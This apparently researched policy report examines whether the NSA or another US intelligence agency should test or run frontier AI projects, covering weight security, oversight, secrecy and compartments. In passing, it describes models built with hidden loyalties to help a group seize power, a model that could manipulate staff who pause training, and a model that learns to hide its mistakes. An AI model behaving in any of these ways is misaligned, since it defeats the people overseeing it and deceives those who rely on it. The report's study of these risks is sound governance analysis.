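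### Judging what a model can do in an attack

The NSA's staff break into foreign networks as part of their work, so they should be good at telling a dangerous model from one that merely scores well on a test. If a model finds a flaw in software that banks use, for example, an agency with its own hackers can compare the model's work with theirs and judge whether the flaw would give a skilled attacker anything new. The agency can also keep its tests classified, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

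The June order largely follows this reasoning, since it lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. But the argument applies only to hacking. Some administration officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times.

### Classified facilities and legal powers

The state can also protect secrets in ways a company cannot. Aschenbrenner lists intensive vetting of employees, the threat of prison for leaking, and physical protection for data centres. Under his plan, researchers would work in secure rooms, be constantly monitored, and have much less freedom to leave their jobs. He concedes that the government's security record is imperfect, but thinks nobody else can protect secrets this important.

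Intelligence agencies use these methods every day, and they have some experience of running AI in secret. Ellis told The Washington Times that the CIA was bringing models onto its classified systems. Running a finished model is a far smaller job than training a new one, however. A cyber operative told Harris and Harris that he knew of no ultra-secure project on the scale that frontier AI would need. They think nobody can bring an existing data centre up to the required standard, so even an agency would need a new one.

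Harris and Harris also think the government's clearance process takes far too long for a project like this, and suggest that good private firms could do background checks better and faster. This weakens the case for giving the agencies the lead, because vetted staff are one of the main things an intelligence agency is supposed to provide. Some of the most useful legal powers do not belong to the agencies either. For example, Harris and Harris want the president to use the Defense Production Act to exempt data centres and power plants from environmental review so that they can be built quickly. A White House official warned them that such exemptions can run into legal trouble.

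### A less public race

Companies announce their models, and rivals can see from each announcement how far they have to catch up. An intelligence agency could work without product launches or a detailed public budget. Aschenbrenner points to the precedent of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 and 1940 urged his colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission in case it helped Germany. Most refused at first because secrecy went against their idea of science, and agreed only as the military stakes became clear.

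A frontier AI project would be much harder to hide than a physics paper. Everyone Harris and Harris spoke to agreed that its energy use would reveal it. Spreading the work over several sites would not help, because intelligence specialists thought the links between the sites would be too easy to attack. China would know about the project from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.

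An agency could still hide details such as the project's methods, results, schedule and building layouts. Harris and Harris worry that local planning records and freedom of information requests would expose some of these. They nevertheless advise the United States to commit publicly to democratic oversight and as much transparency as it can manage, because China could not credibly make the same promise and other countries may have to choose sides. A rival that knows a secret project exists but cannot see how far it has progressed may also assume the worst and race harder.

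### Speed without a new agency

A new agency needs legislation, a budget, a leader and staff, all of which an existing agency already has. Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb shows how a slow start can delay a project. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee on uranium. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central to the work, waited months for funding and received only $6,000. In 1941 the committee spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

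The Special Competitive Studies Project makes a similar argument for the armed forces. A military base would bring military engineers and faster permits, and a general could run the project much as one did in Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine programme. The NSA would gain these advantages only because it is part of the defence department.

Construction may take longer than administration no matter who leads, and giving the NSA the lead would not shorten the wait for power or security. Harris and Harris report that a large gas power plant takes five to seven years to set up, or just over two if the government removes the permitting and supply problems. An expert told them that meeting RAND's second-highest security level would take at least another year and a half to two years under current conditions, though some of that work could go on at the same time.

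### From protection to ownership

On the scale of roles from customer to owner, most of these arguments stop well short of the top.

| Argument | Role it supports by itself | What it would take to support ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Security adviser, or gatekeeper if companies ignore the advice | Evidence that an agency cannot secure a model in a company's data centre |
| Warning of foreign projects | Adviser to whoever runs the project | A reason why intelligence would reach a separate leader too late |
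| Judging cyber capability | Tester | A reason for the tester to build models too, and so to judge its own work |
| Facilities and legal powers | Security adviser, or host for a company's model | Classified sites large enough to train a frontier model |
| A less public race | Gatekeeper over what companies publish | A way to hide a project of this size, or proof that hiding its details is enough |
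| Speed | Owner, though any existing department would do | Evidence that an intelligence agency would start sooner than Energy or the armed forces |

The best argument for having the agency that protects a model also own it is probably that information about threats is secret. Suppose the NSA learns from a source in a foreign service that attackers can read data from a particular chip. If it warns the company, engineers will start replacing the chip, and the foreign service may notice and find the source. An agency that held the model itself could make the change quietly. But the government already deals with this problem in defence contracting by giving some of a company's staff security clearances and telling them what they need to know. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin assumes this kind of arrangement.

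A more direct argument for state ownership is that advanced AI could give a company too much power. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent system could let the head of a company overthrow the government, and that no private executive should control one. He points out that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished weapon. If advanced AI belongs in the same category, the state should take custody of it no matter how well the company protects it from spies.

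But this argument supports control by a government answerable to voters, not by an intelligence agency in particular. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the project's key officials should need Senate confirmation. He also warns against repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the government hid from Congress and even from the vice president. To justify putting the NSA in charge, an advocate would have to show that it would run the project better than the Energy Department would with the NSA's help, and none of these writers tries to do so.

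## The case against, and proposals for a smaller role

Few people have argued directly against an intelligence agency leading frontier AI, because few have proposed it. Some critics dislike the testing role the NSA received in June 2026, and their arguments would be stronger if the agency owned the models. Others oppose any single government project and would object just as much if the Energy Department ran it.

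### Objections to an intelligence agency

A company that disagrees with a judgment about its model needs to know what standard was used. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026), president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that the June order keeps that standard secret. She expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores. But she thinks the engineers who built the models may not learn the scores if they lack clearances, and that many of the people who defend critical infrastructure won't either.

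She points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She also sees no way to get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. By contrast, regulators of drugs and vehicles publish criteria, invite comments on proposed rules or keep records that courts and journalists can examine.

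Secrecy also makes it hard to tell an honest judgment from a hostile one. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction", according to Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google*. But he thought giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the defence department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic had sued. The NSA's director, who would judge Anthropic's models, answered to the head of the department Anthropic was suing.

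Hickok concedes the main counterargument, that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker reason to deny companies an appeal. A panel of outsiders with security clearances could review a disputed case without revealing the test, and officials could publish a general description of the threshold. Congress could therefore address much of the objection and still leave testing with the NSA. If the NSA owned the models, however, there would be no separate company to appeal.

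Another worry is that an agency that breaks into foreign networks would have its own uses for a model with strong hacking abilities. Suppose a test shows that a new model can find unknown flaws in a common brand of router. A purely defensive body would want the manufacturer to fix the flaws before the model was released. The NSA would want that too, but its signals intelligence staff could also use the flaws to get into foreign routers until they were fixed. Those staff would have a reason to argue for early access for themselves and for delaying disclosure to others.

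No public case shows the NSA judging a frontier model in this way. The closest evidence comes from the rest of the defence department. In his section of *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen, Council on Foreign Relations), Matthew Ferren writes that the Pentagon wants almost $30 billion for its own AI infrastructure and is working on cyberattacks that use AI. The Pentagon applied the supply-chain label to Anthropic in February 2026, after the company declined to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It then kept using Anthropic's model Claude while it struggled to find a replacement. As a customer, the department needed Anthropic's agreement to remove the restrictions, which an owner would not need.

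Vinh Nguyen, the other contributor, in effect makes the best reply. He thinks the labs lack the national security experience to judge which risks matter, while security officials lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones, so testing models together would correct both problems. This addresses competence but does not remove the conflict of interest. The US government has a procedure meant to manage that conflict for software flaws. Under this procedure, called the equities process, officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for the government's own use. The June order sets up nothing similar for decisions about models.

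Hickok also expects the order to reduce foreign trust in the United States, predicting that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use and that allies will look for other suppliers. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), it was unclear under the May draft of the order whether a company that gave the US government up to 90 days of early access to a model could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. An ally that could not run its own tests would have to rely on American results or wait.

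Hickok offers no lost contract or survey to support her prediction. She also says that few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that someone can shut off overnight, but the clearest example of that came from a civilian body, the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department formally took the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. Foreign customers have reason to worry about American control whoever exercises it. The NSA adds another problem, because a foreign buyer cannot know whether the agency that approved a model also found a flaw in it and said nothing.

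### Objections to any single government project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Forethought calls this its best guess and says it is very uncertain.

When several labs compete, each has staff who could recognise misconduct at a rival and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes labs to sell good models cheaply. A single project would face neither pressure, so the rest of the world would probably get weaker AI, and get it later. The project would also become more closely tied to the government, because the president's attention would no longer be divided among several labs.

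A careful design could soften these effects. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from political lobbying. But a company has to respond to its competitors to survive, whereas a government can abandon rules like these whenever it chooses.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), argues that advanced AI could help a leader or small group seize power. Anyone who attempts this today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. A leader could remove this check by replacing those people with AI systems loyal only to him. A senior figure in an AI project could also build hidden loyalties into models that the government and the army later adopt. Even without wide adoption, a small group might have sole access to the best systems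 for hacking, weapons design and strategy. The report argues that government centralisation makes this last risk worse because it could give one project a lead of many years. All of these risks depend on AI much more advanced than the models available when the report came out in April 2025.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also rates a US national project poorly. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. They rate a national project as high risk for loss of control over AI, war between great powers and lasting authoritarian rule, but low risk for misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors. They rate the present approach, light regulation of private labs, as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium risk for war and authoritarian rule. By these ratings, moving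 to a national project would lower the risk of misuse but raise the risks of war and authoritarian rule. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and someone less worried about an arms race could reasonably score the options differently.

None of these arguments is specific to intelligence agencies, but an intelligence lead would probably make hidden loyalties harder to find. Auditors may need access to a model's inner workings and training data to detect them, and the Forethought report on coups warns that a project might refuse this access, perhaps on national security grounds. A classified project would normally refuse it to anyone outside the right compartment.

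Defenders answer that foreign spies may find a civilian-led project easier to penetrate, and that a stolen model would put the same power in the hands of a hostile state. Forethought accepts part of this, since a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and probably more money and government help to protect them. But it would be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Forethought suspects that centralisation would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China. The risk of spying also doesn't require an intelligence agency to lead, since the government could impose the same vetting and security rules on a civilian department.

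David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected to the delay and phoned Trump on the morning of the planned signing in May to pass on industry concerns. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these as concerns that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American development and hand China the lead. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that officials had believed until the night before that Sacks supported the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) says that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined the push against the order, though Musk denied killing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary review.

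Ninety days is a long time in an industry where, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted in a comment cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein, companies had recently released six models within three months. A review body with few staff could soon have a backlog. Sacks much preferred the version that Trump signed in June. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured the 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he called the shorter window "a game changer" that would let labs comply without delaying their releases. He also said that officials meant the order to apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, not to each new version of an existing model.

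Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text was otherwise almost identical to a leaked draft. Sacks seems to have objected far more to the length of the review than to the agency in charge of it. Still, an intelligence agency could take longer than most reviewers, since its testers need clearances and work on separate networks. Nguyen warns that frontier models improve within months, so a benchmark that changes slowly would measure old models against old threats.

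Frazier and Rozenshtein concede most of the drawbacks, including that a secret NSA benchmark gives officials a way to favor some companies over others and that a voluntary scheme can become a template for a mandatory one. They think the cyber threat justifies accepting these drawbacks. Without a settled process, they argue, the government would get access through back channels on terms that change from case to case, and would probably overreact after the first serious attack.

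### Who would decide under the smaller roles

Several proposals use what the agencies know without giving them the lead. The main difference between them is who has the final say.

| Arrangement | The agencies' job | Who judges whether a model is dangerous | Who decides on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security provider only | Help protect weights and data centres | Civilian regulators and independent testers | The company, or a regulator if the law gives it that power |
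| Tester for cyber threats only | Measure hacking ability | The NSA's director | The company |
| Civilian lead with agency staff attached | Lend cleared experts | The head of the civilian body | The civilian body, if Congress gives it that power |
| Central project with built-in safeguards | Carry urgent warnings, and perhaps secure the site | A board of technical experts | The board on training and internal use; elected leaders on strategy |

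Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would limit the agencies to helping AI companies with security. He uses RAND's five-level security scale. In 2024 no AI company reached level 3, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. He thinks companies may need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies to reach levels 4 and 5, which concern attacks by states.

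Civilian regulators would handle almost everything else in his scheme. Companies would tell the government about large training runs in advance, and might later need approval for them. Regulators could also come to decide on releases, based on independent tests. To find undeclared training runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors would learn whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the check would not expose company secrets.

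Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme, which would give companies a strong reason to comply. In the longer term, he favours a project shared by the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks could be more secure and more legitimate than a purely national one. That would address the objection about foreign trust better than any arrangement run by the NSA alone.

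The June order already makes the NSA a tester for cyber threats. The Federation of American Scientists would keep this arrangement but have the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would make mistakes easier to catch, but the assessors would not be independent of the defence department, which would appoint them and already pays them for other work.

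It may also be hard to keep the NSA's role limited to hacking. Nguyen wants the definition of a covered model to include whole AI systems at the forefront of autonomous operations or scientific reasoning. The NSA would then be judging systems in fields where its experience breaking into networks gives it no special knowledge.

Under a civilian lead, a body such as CAISI would run the tests and the agencies would lend it people. An NSA hacker with the right clearance could join the team for a year, help design the cyber tests and warn colleagues about methods that foreign services use. The civilian head would still decide what the results mean and what to publish, although publishing anything classified would need an agency's permission. OpenAI has proposed a strong version of civilian leadership, though borrowing NSA staff is not central to its proposal. According to The Decoder's *Trump's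 new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI wants mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder notes that such rules would also favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI.

CAISI is poorly placed to take this on. Transformer describes it as having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the government or at the labs has to listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which shows that a civilian body can lose its independence even when no intelligence agency is involved.

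Members of Congress have suggested several remedies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the organisations that audit AI models. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, State or Defence. The NSA is part of the defence department, so moving CAISI there would defeat much of the purpose of a civilian lead.

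Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a single government project for frontier AI development, with built-in checks. A civilian-led board would make decisions about technical safety. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before and after the main training run, before any internal use, and before the model gains access to new systems. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

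Even junior technical staff could stop a training run that looked dangerous. They would contact a colleague assigned to carry out pauses, who would have no contact with the model while on that duty so that it could not manipulate them. The staff who requested the pause might have an hour to justify it to the audit and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. The wider government would decide how to use the models against rivals and whether to negotiate with those rivals, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between safety and strategy is not sharp.

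She suggests giving the NSA the narrow job of running an emergency channel for warnings about dangerous capabilities. The channel would be modeled on CRITIC, a system dating from 1959 that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for critical messages to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also place research on verifying international AI agreements in an Energy Department laboratory, with lighter clearance rules so that foreign partners could take part.

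Her design answers the objection that nobody could say no to a secret project. It is less convincing as an answer to Forethought's question about what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. Congress could give the board its authority by law, but the board could use that authority only if staff kept bringing it honest evidence and the president accepted its refusals.

### How Britain divides the work

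Britain already combines several of these ideas. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, yet much of its work is public. It gives security advice to companies and households, and in January 2024 it published an assessment of how AI would change cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and works with the cyber centre.

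AISI has close links with intelligence and with the top of government. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but its findings inform the work of British regulators.

AISI is also much larger than CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million and reports that AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, which would be a little under $90 million. There is no comparable public figure for the National Cyber Security Centre, because Britain publishes one combined budget for its three main intelligence agencies.

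AISI's results reach the public partly through system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer suggests that AISI has been better at this work. Money probably explains part of the gap, and politics may too, since the administration told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. The companies write the cards, so the cards do not show everything that either body found.

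The British arrangement is good evidence that a civilian tester can work closely with an intelligence agency and still get its findings published. It also slightly weakens the objection about foreign trust, because two American companies let a foreign government's institute with GCHQ connections examine their models and then published the results. However, Britain is a close ally, and the institute was not part of GCHQ.

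The British example provides much less evidence about what would happen if an intelligence agency were in charge. Neither body builds frontier models or holds their weights, so neither has had to decide whether to publish a weakness in a model that its own government uses for spying. The National Cyber Security Centre's publications show that part of GCHQ can be open about defence, but outsiders cannot see what the rest of the agency withholds.

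### Four disputes of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of tyranny is worth accepting for a better chance of staying ahead of China. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact:

- **Secrecy:** Would clearances and compartments protect a model better than strong security at a company, and would they slow down the work of making it safe?
- **Expertise:** Do the agencies have the computing and the people to train a frontier model, or to judge one on anything besides hacking, and could they get them?
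- **Oversight:** Could Congress, the courts and inspectors discover misuse inside a classified project and stop it?
- **Sharing of findings:** Would a safety finding made inside the project reach the outside researchers who need it, and would it reach them in time?

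## Would secrecy and compartments keep an AI project safe?

Secrecy could stop thieves from copying an AI project's weights, but it could also make the project more dangerous by limiting which of its own staff learn that a model has a fault. An agency could therefore be a bad place to do safety research even if it is good at keeping spies out.

### What the highest security level demands

Arguments about theft mostly rely on a five-level security scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes the measures from the levels below it.

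| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, limits on shared accounts |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, monitoring of staff, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
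| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

An attacker who breaks one independent layer of security still has to defeat the others. Limiting how fast data can leave helps because a frontier model's weights can fill terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a single terabyte, which gives defenders time to notice.

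At level 5, weights not serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. The rules have to stop even people with approved access from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. The organisation makes its own hardware and software or gets them from an extremely reliable supplier, and engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix an urgent fault. RAND claims only that such a system could plausibly stop most top-priority attacks, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach level 5.

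The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others said cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

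Part of the 2024 verdict is now out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that an organisation could build a level 5 site today with proven technology, including devices that let data pass in only one direction. But that site would only run finished models. Training new ones is harder to isolate, because researchers keep changing the code and the data.

Standards for the higher levels are also at an early stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. The agenda of a workshop NIST (2026) held in July lists talks on level 3 and level 5 standards. IFP, a US think tank, wants an NSA centre for software assurance to improve and share methods of auditing code.

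Research ideas are harder to guard than weights, since some can be explained in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to such ideas. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can save a rival a great deal of time and money. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely at conferences and staff recruited by foreign intelligence services.

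The main proposed remedy is to divide the work into compartments. At the highest security level, only cleared staff may work on the most sensitive ideas, nobody works from home, and security officers restrict travel. Staff might have to live on site. An intelligence agency already follows many of these rules, whereas an AI company would have to change almost everything about how it works. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

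### What companies and agencies have lost

The AI companies' security has improved since 2024, when, according to Belfield, none of them had reached level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at roughly that level now. But in the 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of a task force on level 5 said researchers at AI labs still sometimes kept model weights on their laptops, which breaks a level 2 rule.

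The newsletter also lists known security lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Anthropic could cut off that access, but a company can't take back leaked weights. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

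Insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all of its work. Nobody has confirmed these claims in public, though a state that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

The agencies have suffered large losses of their own, four of which came to light between 2013 and 2017.

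| Case | What the agency lost | Route | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, NSA | About 1.5 million documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee; he disputed the committee's account | A contractor with administrator's access copied files and carried them out | Almost a year, from mid-2012 to June 2013 |
| Harold Martin, NSA and other agencies | Up to 50 terabytes, according to prosecutors | A contractor took papers and digital files home | About 20 years, until his arrest in August 2016 |
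| Shadow Brokers, NSA | A collection of hacking tools of unknown size | Not publicly established | Unknown; the first files, released in August 2016, dated from 2013 |
| Vault 7, CIA | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, according to the CIA | An employee copied the files of the agency's hacking unit | About a year, until WikiLeaks published some of them in March 2017 |

Snowden got around the need-to-know rule because he helped run the computers. Administrators often need access to files they have no reason to read. Martin seems to have been a hoarder, and prosecutors never showed that he passed anything on. But he kept secrets in his house, his car and a garden shed, where a burglar could have stolen them.

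The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members nobody has publicly identified, did the most damage to outsiders. In April 2017 they published EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft, which released a fix a month before the leak. Many users had not installed the fix when two attacks used the tool. WannaCry, in May, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. NotPetya, in June, cost its victims more than $10 billion. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no remedy comparable to Microsoft's fix.

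In October 2017, CIA investigators looking into a theft from the agency's hacking unit reported that the unit had put building its tools ahead of securing them. Staff shared administrator passwords, nothing effective stopped them from using removable drives, and the agency had not divided most of its sensitive hacking tools into compartments. The system also kept such poor records of who did what that the investigators could only guess how much had been stolen. The unit was one of the most secretive offices in the US government, but by sharing passwords it fell short of RAND's level 1.

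The Vault 7 case shows that an agency's formal rules are a poor guide to its practice. It is not evidence that compartments fail, because the unit hardly used them. RAND's level 5 requires the same protection as Top Secret compartmented information, and the NSA's most sensitive files already had that classification when Snowden copied some of them. RAND treats this protection as one requirement among dozens.

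Known leaks are a biased sample. They leave out the secrets that agencies have kept for decades, which may number in the thousands, and the thefts that nobody noticed. The CIA's investigators admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and published nothing, the agency might still not have known. The companies' record has the same gaps, and it is shorter and covers far fewer secrets. The two records don't show who would guard a model better, but they do show that trusted insiders can defeat an agency's defences and that the agency can take a year or more to find out.

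### How the risk grows with the number of people

A simple formula gives a feel for the insider problem. Suppose that N people know a secret for t years, and that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any one year. The expected number of leaks is p × N × t, and the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−pNt)

The value of p is hard to estimate. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated it from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Snowden exposed one of them, PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting internet communications. Grimes assumed that the NSA's whole staff of 30,000 had kept PRISM secret for six years, and that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by then. That gives p of about 0.000004, or four leaks a year for every million people who know the secret.

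The original formula in his paper was wrong when the number of people changed over time, and some of his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as the years passed, which is impossible. Critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* asked how the paper had got through peer review. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) repaired the formula and left the results for a constant number of people unchanged. He reused the repaired formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

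If p is 0.000004, a project of 5,000 people has about an 18 percent chance of a leak within ten years. With 30,000 people, the chance is about 70 percent, or 68 percent under Grimes's slightly different version of the formula.

The low value of p is an underestimate if, as is likely, most NSA employees knew nothing about PRISM. If only 3,000 people did, the same method gives a value about ten times higher. Grimes's highest estimate, 0.000245, comes from the FBI's forensic laboratory, where a scientist exposed unreliable tests after years of complaining to his superiors. The table shows the chance of a leak within ten years for each value.

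| People who know the secret | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.00004 | p = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 500 | 2% | 18% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 30,000 | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Compartments make each leak smaller, but by the same formula they don't make leaks less likely overall. Suppose a project divides 30,000 people into 60 compartments of 500, each with its own secret. At the lowest value of p, any one secret has only a 2 percent chance of leaking in ten years. But the chance that at least one of the 60 leaks is still 70 percent, because the project still employs 30,000 people.

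For an AI project, these figures are much better at showing how risk grows with headcount than at predicting a theft. Grimes counted only leaks by insiders that made a secret public, so he left out exposure by outsiders, which would include hacking, and spies who quietly report to a foreign service. The formula also treats everyone alike, although a systems administrator can do far more harm than an accountant. Its lowest value of p is based on secrets that came out, so it could be too high. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it.

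### When one group sees a fault and another could fix it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data for an AI company and wants to know how another team's efficient training method depends on the data. At the first level of secrecy, the company has no compartments, and a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second, there is an informal need-to-know rule, so her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At the third, the compartments have code names, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At the fourth, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy.

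At the fifth level she does not know who works on the method. An administrative office that cannot read technical material passes on her request. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it to her compartment on a removable drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a ban at this level on working in more than one top compartment. They concede that the ban especially hampers AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

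The system is slow, but it can still work for Dr Chen because she knows what to ask. With safety problems, people often don't. Suppose that training on some of her data makes a model hide its mistakes, and that testers in another compartment notice. The testers don't know which data went into the model. Dr Chen knows the data but doesn't know that anything is wrong, so neither has a question to send through the administrative office. The need-to-know rule works only if somebody already knows who needs the information, and with a new kind of fault, it may be that nobody does.

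Only one of the RAND project's twenty workshop participants listed expertise in AI safety. The group's judgments about how compartments affect productivity and security therefore draw on much broader expertise than any it could make about their effect on safety research.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project ran into this problem with uranium. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs, while scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were enriching uranium but not how the weapon would work. Most of the workers below them did not know what they were making.

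The physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos, told this story in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring the purity of its uranium, so Los Alamos wanted to send a colleague, Emilio Segrè, to help. The Army at first resisted letting him see the plant. Inside, he saw men wheeling around a large container of green liquid, which was uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was enriched. They said they would, and he asked whether it might explode.

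The Army had learned roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb takes and wrongly assumed that any smaller amount was safe. Uranium atoms release neutrons as they split, and those neutrons split other atoms. Water slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting the kind of uranium that Oak Ridge was collecting. A far smaller amount can therefore start a chain reaction if it is dissolved in water. The burst of radiation could kill the people in the room, though there would be no atomic explosion.

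Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had Segrè inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant. Meanwhile, one Los Alamos group calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry material. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to deliver the results. Oppenheimer told him which technical people had to attend the meeting. If the Army refused to let him explain the physics, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless those people were fully informed.

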